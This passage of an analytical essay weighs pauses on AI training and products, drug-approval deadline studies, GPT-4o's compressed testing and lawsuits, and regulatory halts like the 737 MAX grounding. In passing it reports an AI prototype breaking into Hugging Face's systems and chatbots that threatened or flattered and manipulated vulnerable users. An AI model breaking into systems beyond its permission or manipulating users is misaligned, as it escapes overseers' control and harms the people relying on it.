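Someone falsely added Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to the early list of signatories. China's president, Xi Jinping, was also falsely listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. LeCun opposed the letter. In an online discussion in April 2023 with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, he said he favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research, because slowing it would also slow the discovery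 of ways to make AI safer.

Ng thought that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be bad policy. He also doubted the danger. A few months later, he responded to warnings about human extinction with a letter to his readers titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, which called for a conversation about "the realistic risks".

LeCun and Ng's conclusion follows from their premise: if stronger models are not especially dangerous, halting research loses useful knowledge and prevents little harm. LeCun's distinction between research and products was reasonable when a chatbot could do little more than write text, but it is harder to defend now that a research prototype has broken into another company's computers.

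### Critics who wanted a different remedy

Sam Altman replied to the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April. He said he really agreed with "parts of the thrust", according to Fox News, and cited OpenAI's months of safety work on GPT-4 before its release. But he didn't consider the letter "the optimal way to address" the problem. He said it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". But it was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

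Altman did not dispute the danger. Fortune (2023) reported that at the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was also right that FLI had left out a good deal, because a developer could connect GPT-4 to other software or give it new tools without training a more powerful model.

His other points are less convincing. The safety work on GPT-4 came too late for Bing's first users. And if OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, it could easily have promised not to. The main drawback for OpenAI would have been a smaller lead, because rivals could have used the six months to train models up to GPT-4's level.

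Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, refused to sign the letter because FLI was asking for too little. He predicted in TIME that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought it could easily take 30 years to learn how to build one safely, and that people would not get a second try. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a cap on computing power that fell over time, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not expect governments to agree to any of this.

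Yudkowsky quoted Satya Nadella's boast about making Google dance as a sign of how lightly the industry took the danger. But haste is almost irrelevant to his argument, because he thought that even a careful company did not know how to build such an AI safely. It depends heavily on his near-certainty that building one would be fatal. FLI needed only the weaker claim that the risk was serious and that nobody had shown it to be manageable, so people who thought Yudkowsky far too pessimistic could still sign its letter. Yudkowsky himself thought the six-month pause FLI proposed was better than nothing.

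*Coordinated Pausing*, a later proposal, would make a halt depend on tests of particular models, which neither FLI nor Yudkowsky did. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together if the results were bad. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. A developer in a hurry could keep training stronger models as long as its models passed, but its haste would matter if it had rushed the tests.

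### Critics who thought a pause unworkable

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said a pause would not "solve the challenges" and that he did not understand how one could work globally, as Rigby reported in *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won’t ‘solve challenges’*. He preferred to focus on how best to use AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google to speak freely about AI's risks, was far more worried than Gates but did not sign the letter calling for a pause either, because he thought a pause was unrealistic, according to Fortune (2023).

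Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard example from game theory to describe the difficulty. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to train a stronger model or pause. From best to worst, the outcomes for each laboratory are training while the other pauses (3 points), both pausing (2), both training (1), and pausing alone (0). In the table, laboratory A's score comes first.

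| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A trains | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each score one point more by training, whatever the other does. So both train and get one point each, although they would have got two each if both had paused. A penalty of more than one point for training would make pausing the better choice for each, whatever the other did.

For this reason, FLI asked for a verifiable pause that included everyone. Gates questioned who would verify the pause and punish violators, especially across borders, and in 2023 nobody could. FLI could point to governments as a fallback, but no international body was inspecting data centres.

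The scores also apply only if both laboratories would rather pause together than race. A laboratory that thinks the danger is small and the profits large would prefer to race. Whether a voluntary pause can work therefore depends partly on how serious the laboratories think the danger is.

FLI also told people who feared that other countries would overtake America that six months is not long enough to catch up. That depends on how far ahead the leaders are. Dario Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With a lead that small, a company that paused alone for six months would probably fall behind an American rival, and America as a whole could lose most of its lead over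 China.

### Critics who thought FLI had ignored products already in use

FLI had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support its claim about profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that harm comes from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", not from imaginary digital minds. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media and answer for what their products write.

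Mitchell was one of the four, and her warning about Bing's vulnerable users fits this argument. Halting GPT-5 does nothing for a person whom a chatbot encourages to commit suicide. But the group went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the current harms. FLI had asked for watermarks on synthetic media, as the group acknowledged, and for legal liability, though not for any immediate change to existing products.

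Gebru and colleagues also rejected FLI's emphasis on speed. They denied that the race was inevitable and that people could only choose its pace, and attributed it to decisions that companies make for profit. A slower industry with the same aims would not have satisfied them because, in their view, a company that took its time could exploit just as many workers.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger FLI raised, they named a version that was already hurting people. FLI asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried about people who trust a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41. A pause on new models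 "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models", they wrote, and they proposed product safety and consumer protection rules for each kind of use.

This is clearly right about deployed models. For example, FLI's own FAQs mention, as evidence of the risks, a person who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that the pause would have left running.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case against containing AI is less persuasive. They noted that the knowledge needed to build language models was already widespread, and that a compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, but FLI wanted to stop a few very expensive training runs, not recall old models. They also argued that new abilities and risks would come from connecting models to other software rather than from making them larger. They were partly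 right, since the models that broke into Hugging Face could act on the internet as well as write. But they treated loss of control as a science-fiction worry, and that break-in looks like a small case of it.

### Supporting one pause and not the other

The case for pausing a product depends on what the existing system does to its users, while the case for pausing training depends on what a future system could do and whether anyone could control it. A person can therefore consistently support either pause and reject the other.

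Someone might think that Bing's chatbot could drive a vulnerable user to suicide, but agree with LeCun that stronger models are not especially dangerous to build. This person should want the chatbot taken offline and the research to continue, perhaps because a better model would be less likely to threaten anyone. Someone else might find Bing's insults trivial but believe that nobody could control a model far beyond GPT-4. That person would want to stop the training and leave Bing online. A low rate of hostile replies from Bing should reassure the first person but not the second, because it is almost no evidence about how the next model will behave.

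Some people wanted both. Marcus signed FLI's letter a month after he had called for a pause on wide deployment until there were rules.

A rushed launch is fairly weak evidence that the training was rushed too. Microsoft may have hurried GPT-4 into Bing, but OpenAI spent more than half a year on safety work before releasing the model itself.

Taking ChatGPT and Bing offline would probably also have slowed the race to train stronger models that FLI complained about. Revenue from products helps pay for the next model, and competition for customers gives companies a reason to train it quickly. FLI did not ask for a pause on products, which made its request easier to accept but left one cause of the race in place.

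### What followed

No developer announced the pause. Musk admitted in June that he had never expected anyone to agree to it, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. If OpenAI did delay training GPT-5, it may have temporarily done part of what FLI wanted, but without committing to the delay or letting anyone verify it.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter as FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop either. He said that many executives had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but that they were trapped in a "race to the bottom" and "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success because it had made voicing fears about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the coming AI safety summit in Britain.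 He still wanted a pause on stronger models until they could meet agreed safety standards.

Marcus was less satisfied. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), he wrote that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and that no new laws had passed. His assessment better measures the outcome against what FLI had demanded. The letter probably made the subject more respectable, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a political issue, and the hearings might well have taken place without the letter.

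In late 2026, campaigners are asking for more than FLI did in 2023, and some companies have begun to pause training briefly and voluntarily. The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI published in 2025 and 134,015 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human intelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but they did not ask it to slow AI down yet. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training by 18 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI began training a stronger model ten days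 later. OpenAI halted training again in September. Anthropic has put off training its next model from November until at least January, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This delay is close to FLI's original idea because Anthropic did not wait for a fault, but it involves only one company and lasts weeks rather than six months. Two proposals in Congress have not become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

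## Whether a rushed release predicts harm

The people who wanted Bing's chatbot unplugged and those who wanted training paused both assumed that a rushed product is more likely than a carefully prepared one to have serious undiscovered faults. That is plausible, but Bing and Bard can't confirm it, because Microsoft and Google seem to have rushed both and a test would need unhurried launches for comparison. Nobody seems to have made that comparison across a large number of AI products. The best measured evidence comes from medicines, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to deadlines and there are records of what goes wrong with drugs after it approves them.

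### Drugs approved close to a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

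In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or its label gained a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% had a severe problem, compared with 3% of the others.

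The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records were missing "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages represent only about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few warnings can change the result substantially.

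Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 337 drugs. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal figure is uncertain because very few drugs are ever withdrawn. They also confirmed that the deadlines change when the FDA decides. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and there was no such peak before the law. In this account, an approaching deadline is likely to compromise the last tasks in a review, such as deciding what the label should warn doctors about.

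The link could instead arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Such drugs would be riskier however long the FDA took. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out. They still found the link after allowing for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and when they compared near-deadline drugs with ones that had spent a similar time in review before there were deadlines.

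In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After correcting both, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had responded to the original study, so the agency's side was defending its own record, but that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* that later safety problems don't seem to be detectable in the data that reviewers have before approval. If so, a few more weeks with the same data would not have helped.

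Nicholas Downing and colleagues (JAMA, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. About a third of the drugs had at least one safety event. Healio (2017) reported that 23.6% of all the drugs were approved near the deadline. These drugs had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This effect is smaller than Carpenter's estimate but in the same direction, though the two samples overlap in time and probably share some drugs. Downing and colleagues urged caution in interpreting the findings, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics* (2017).

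They found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. These were probably the easy cases, which supports the FDA's point that the time a review takes partly reflects the drug. A quick decision is therefore not necessarily a hurried one, and the number of days between ChatGPT's release and Bing's, for example, is poor evidence of danger.

### Drugs approved in December

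A cleaner test would use a deadline unrelated to how difficult the drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, used calendar dates such as the end of the year. They knew of no regulator with a formal target for the end of December, but regulators seem to like to finish pending work before the new year. In the United States, 15% of approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the 8% or so expected from an even spread. In a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, December's share was 21%. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before the Lunar New Year, but neither rose before the other region's holiday.

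Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The European estimate is fairly precise, but the American one is only just distinguishable from zero. The difference was larger in years when a greater share of approvals came in December, as one would expect if rushing caused it.

Cohen and colleagues checked several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, so regulators don't seem to have saved up the hard cases. Drugs with a December due date were no more dangerous either, which suggests that companies hadn't timed their riskiest applications to fall due then. Allowing for the size of the market also made little difference, even though popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them.

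Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. That estimate is less reliable than the 20% figure because it assumes the drugs caused the excess reported deaths, while a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug. They also admitted that they could not measure the benefits. If regulators are usually too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm by getting a useful drug to patients.

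A rush before a deadline probably makes later safety problems more common. The December study is the best evidence for this, since it is hard to see why more dangerous drugs would otherwise be approved at that time of year. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the FDA's reanalysis is a reason to distrust the larger estimates. Even on Carpenter's corrected figures, 85% of near-deadline drugs had no severe problem. When problems did appear, the drug usually stayed on sale with a stronger warning. Downing and colleagues counted 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, but only three withdrawals.

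A drug that reaches the FDA has already been through years of human trials, so only the final review is rushed. An AI company can rush the whole process, so haste might be a stronger sign of trouble in AI than in medicine. But the company can also change its product within hours of finding a fault.

### Faster releases of Firefox

Software might be a closer comparison. In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser every six weeks instead of about once a year, partly to keep up with Google's Chrome. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared crash reports and bug records from before and after the change.

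Khomh and colleagues found no significant difference between the older and newer versions in the daily number of crashes or of bugs found after release. Developers fixed bugs faster in the newer versions, but fixed a smaller proportion of them because they left the harder ones for later versions. The one clear deterioration was that when a newer version crashed, it had typically been running for six minutes, compared with 11 for the older ones. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that several other big changes made to the browser at the same time might explain this.

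The Firefox study's findings mostly differ from those of the drug studies but don't contradict them, because Mozilla was releasing more often without necessarily rushing. Each new version contained less, and a feature that wasn't ready could wait six weeks for the next one. Every version still spent 18 weeks or more in three rounds of testing, with roughly 100,000, then a million, then 10 million users. The engineer remembered Firefox 4, which was developed under the old, slow system, as a crisis because it "took so long to complete".

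A closer parallel to a rushed launch is an urgent patch that Mozilla adds to a version already near release. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) argued that such patches could cause failures because they upset the balance between new work and quality, and noted that nobody had yet measured their effect on the number of faults.

For AI, this suggests paying more attention to which checks a company skipped than to how often it releases models. OpenAI could launch a model every month without rushing any of them if it fully tested each one. A model that took two years to develop would still be rushed if the company skipped the last check to meet a deadline.

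### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. The company had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously, and had since written a protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the protocol. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in a single week.

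A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests agreed that they took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team member also said, "Let's not do it again." The team had done dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities beforehand. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

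This is one of the best documented cases of haste in AI because the company conceded the main fact. GPT-4o fits the definition of a rushed release if squeezing the tests into a week counts as cutting them short, which OpenAI would dispute. The fallback plan was sensible because it meant that a bad result need not have delayed the launch. That gave the testers' managers less reason to ignore one. But the plan could help only with faults that the tests could find in a week. The employees who complained mostly expected the model to pass, so they were objecting to the company treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

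### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege in Raine v. OpenAI that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to get ahead of a Google announcement, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the complaints.

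The litigation has grown since. In 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on a suit in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three new suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Not all of these cases depend on the claim that a release was rushed. The states' complaints, for example, resemble those they had brought against Meta over teenagers and social media.

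Raine and the seven suits from November 2025 were still open in the autumn of 2026, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that tracks corporate misconduct. The suits' claims about haste and its consequences are still allegations. OpenAI has conceded that one set of tests was compressed into a week, but not that longer testing would have saved anyone.

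The tests that OpenAI hurried had little to do with the harm the families allege. They were for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. Another month of asking GPT-4o about pathogens would not have revealed how it talked to one despairing teenager over many weeks. The families can reasonably reply that a company that hurries one kind of test probably hurries others, but that is indirect evidence. The alleged internal warnings would be much better evidence because they concern the fault at issue. If the families can prove that OpenAI received them and launched anyway, their complaint will be more about OpenAI overruling people who had found the problem than about speed.

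Adam Raine died 11 months after GPT-4o's launch. By then OpenAI had changed the model repeatedly and had seen how a very large number of people used it. A hurried week in May 2024 could explain why the company didn't know about a fault in June, but it is a weaker explanation for not knowing about it the following spring.

Even if the families win, their cases won't show how well a rushed release predicts harm in general. That would require knowing how many rushed models harmed nobody and how many models released without rushing harmed someone.

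### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 5% of new AI products have a serious hidden fault, and that haste is three times as common among the faulty products as among the sound ones. Both numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that a rushed product is faulty:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{rushed})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{rushed})} = \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{rushed} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{rushed} \mid \text{sound})}$$

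The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by three gives 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%. If the product also behaves erratically, and this multiplies the odds by another four, they become 12 to 19, a probability of about 39%.

The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 imaginary products. Companies rushed 60% of the faulty products and 20% of the sound ones. Among the rushed products, 40% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones behave erratically.

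| | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Rushed products | 30 | 190 | About 14% |
| Rushed products that behave erratically | 12 | 19 | About 39% |

Rushing a release nearly triples the probability of a serious fault, but most rushed products still don't have one. If the product also behaves erratically, a serious fault becomes a real possibility, though still not the most likely one.

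The step from 14% to 39% is valid only if, among rushed products, erratic behaviour is four times as common in faulty ones as in sound ones. Someone who got the factor of four from products in general may be counting the same evidence twice. If companies in a hurry tend to skip the last round of training, and this makes a chatbot rude whether or not it has a more serious fault, then rudeness is mostly another sign of the hurry. Someone who already knows the release was rushed learns nothing from the rudeness about more serious faults, and the probability stays at 14%.

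The truth could easily lie in between. If 80% of the faulty rushed products and 40% of the sound ones behave erratically, the odds only double at the last step, and the probability is 24%. This matters for Bing because Gwern hypothesized that Microsoft skipped some of the usual training to save time. Anyone who accepts that hypothesis should be wary of counting the rushed launch and the threats as two separate reasons to expect something worse.

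The factor of three may also be too high. In Carpenter's corrected drug figures, near-deadline approvals had three times the rate of severe problems. But they made up about 54% of the drugs with severe problems and 26% of those without, so haste was only about twice as common among the problem drugs. On that basis, haste would raise a 5% risk to about 10%, though nobody knows the right figure for chatbots.

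### Testing the product directly

A rushed release is mainly a reason to doubt how well the developer looked for faults, so it is most informative just after launch, when outsiders have little other evidence.

Knowing that a product was rushed matters much less once the product has been tested directly. Suppose an outside laboratory has a test that catches nine in ten serious faults and never raises a false alarm. Of the 220 rushed products in the table, 30 are faulty, and the test would catch 27 of them. That leaves three faulty products among the 193 that pass, or about 1.6%. If the laboratory tested all 1,000 products, about 0.5% of those that passed would be faulty. Rushed products that pass are still about three times as likely to be faulty as passing products overall, but the test shrinks the gap from about nine percentage points to about one. Any product that fails is faulty, whether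 or not it was rushed.

Cohen and colleagues proposed that regulators put drug approvals made at busy times into a "holding tank" and review them again in January, before the drugs go on sale. The rush would justify the second review, and what happened to the drug would depend on the result. For a chatbot already in use, the second review could take place with the product online or offline, depending on how much harm the suspected fault could do in the meantime.

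A test result can replace a rushed release as evidence only about the faults the test is designed to find. GPT-4o could have passed every test for catastrophic risks without anyone learning how it treated a suicidal user. Ordinary use is similarly limited, because it reveals rare or slow faults later than common ones. Bing's users found its rudeness within days, but the Raines filed their suit 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, and the drugs in Downing's study that had safety events took a median of 4.2 years to have their first. After a week or two of use, a rushed release is therefore no longer much reason to expect rudeness, but for years it can remain a reason to look for slower harms.

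## What has justified a halt in other industries

If a rushed release is mainly a reason to look for faults, we would expect regulators to halt products because of faults they have found, and seldom because a company hurried. We can check this in aviation, medicine and the car industry, where regulators have long had the power to stop products and have published their reasons for using it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

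On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX, a new model of airliner, crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, gives a central role in both crashes to software called MCAS. Boeing had added it because the model's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

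By 12 March many regulators, including those of China, Britain, France and Germany, had grounded the model, but that evening the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed the agency the two flight paths overlaid, and they looked alike. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, which is when MCAS can activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

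The FAA issued its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), under a law that lets it act immediately in an emergency "related to safety in air commerce". Signs that the crashes might share a cause were enough, without proof of what that cause was. Deaths aren't required either. The last new model the FAA had grounded was Boeing's 787 in 2013, after battery fires that killed nobody, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The 2019 order does not mention Boeing's schedule or its competitors.

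Boeing had been in a hurry. The committee's staff found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. In 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, raised concerns about mistakes that he blamed partly on the push to build more aircraft.

Commercial pressure alone did not ground the 737 MAX. Boeing's rivalry with Airbus was well known when the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and it would have been just as intense if the design had been sound. Knowing about the rivalry didn't help anyone identify which part was dangerous or what Boeing would have to change before flights could resume. Much of the detail about the pressure also emerged only after the crashes, when the House transportation committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The pressure helps explain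 how a dangerous design reached passengers, but the FAA needed evidence of the danger itself to ground the aircraft.

Even an official estimate of the danger had not been enough. In December 2018 the FAA calculated that, without a repair to MCAS, the fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years. It let the aircraft keep flying, having reminded pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on a repair that the agency expected by July 2019. The decision looks less reckless in the light of the FAA's other figures. The estimate was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only about 400 would be flying before the repair. If the risk is the same for every aircraft in every year, the expected number of crashes in those seven months is

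$$\frac{15}{4800 \times 30} \times 400 \times \frac{7}{12} \approx 0.024$$

or roughly a 2% chance of another crash. But the FAA had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If one in ten got it wrong, the chance would be above 20%. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, when federal guidance assumes four, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

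Boeing's haste could reasonably have counted for more at this point. Anyone who knew how hard the company was working to protect its schedule had reason to distrust the convenient assumption that pilots would cope, and to have it tested before more passengers flew. Haste would then have been evidence about a known fault, rather than a sufficient reason to ground the aircraft.

A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that a repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA's review of the flight control system took 20 months. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the grounding after the agency had identified a common cause of the crashes and approved a new design. Airlines still had to make the changes to each existing aircraft before it flew again, and pilots had to complete new training. The FAA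 also made Boeing separate some electrical wiring, although it had nothing to do with the crashes.

### Vioxx

The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. About two million people were taking it, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal, which FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) describes as Merck's decision, made without input from the agency.

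The evidence came from a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon growths from returning. For the first 18 months, patients taking Vioxx and those taking a placebo had similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes, but then the Vioxx group began to have more. The FDA announced on the day of the withdrawal that the independent board monitoring the trial had recommended stopping it. Each year about 1.5 in every 100 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with about 0.8 in 100 on the placebo.

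The FDA correctly told patients that the risk to any one of them was very small. But if all two million users had taken the drug for as long as the patients in the trial, the difference would have meant about 14,000 extra cases a year. A doctor could hardly have noticed this, because many people who take painkillers for arthritis are at an age when heart attacks are common. Only a comparison between large groups could show that the drug was responsible.

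An earlier warning came from a trial reported in 2000, in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck's researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was beneficial. The new information went onto the label in April 2002, and Merck ran longer trials while people went on taking the drug. A convincing result came four years after the first warning.

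Merck never put Vioxx back on sale. The drug had received a priority review, but the FDA denied that such reviews let riskier drugs through, saying the standard of evidence is the same. The studies of drug deadlines give reason to doubt this in general, but it is convincing for Vioxx. The original data covered about 5,000 patients and showed no extra heart attacks, so a few more months with the same data would probably have led to the same decision. A much longer trial before approval might have found the danger, but it would have kept the drug from everyone in the meantime.

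### Accelerated approval

A priority review shortens the time the FDA spends reviewing the evidence. Accelerated approval, which the agency introduced in 1992 for serious diseases with few good treatments, lets a company sell a drug with less evidence. Normally a company has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on something quicker to measure, such as tumour size, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

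In return, the company has to run further trials while the drug is on sale. The FDA can use a faster procedure than usual to withdraw the drug if those trials don't confirm the benefit, if other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company fails to run them with due diligence. A change in the law at the end of 2022 also lets the agency require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug.

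Withdrawing a drug that fails a later trial can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the agency did not withdraw its approval until April 2023. A company already selling a product has a strong incentive to dispute such results.

Microsoft defended its Bing preview in similar terms, but a drug company, unlike Microsoft, has to name the trial that will settle whether its drug works, and knows that a bad result can end its sales. Accepting weak evidence is also easier to justify for a cancer drug than for a chatbot, because a patient may have no other treatment, while anyone waiting for the new Bing could use an ordinary search engine.

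### Car recalls and Cruise

American law requires a carmaker to recall cars with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a "significant number of failures", meaning any more than a trivial number, can establish a defect. The carmaker must tell the owners and then repair the cars for free, replace them or refund the price. People usually keep driving in the meantime, so a recall is closer to repairing a chatbot in service than to taking it offline. Carmakers now carry out some recalls by sending new software to the cars.

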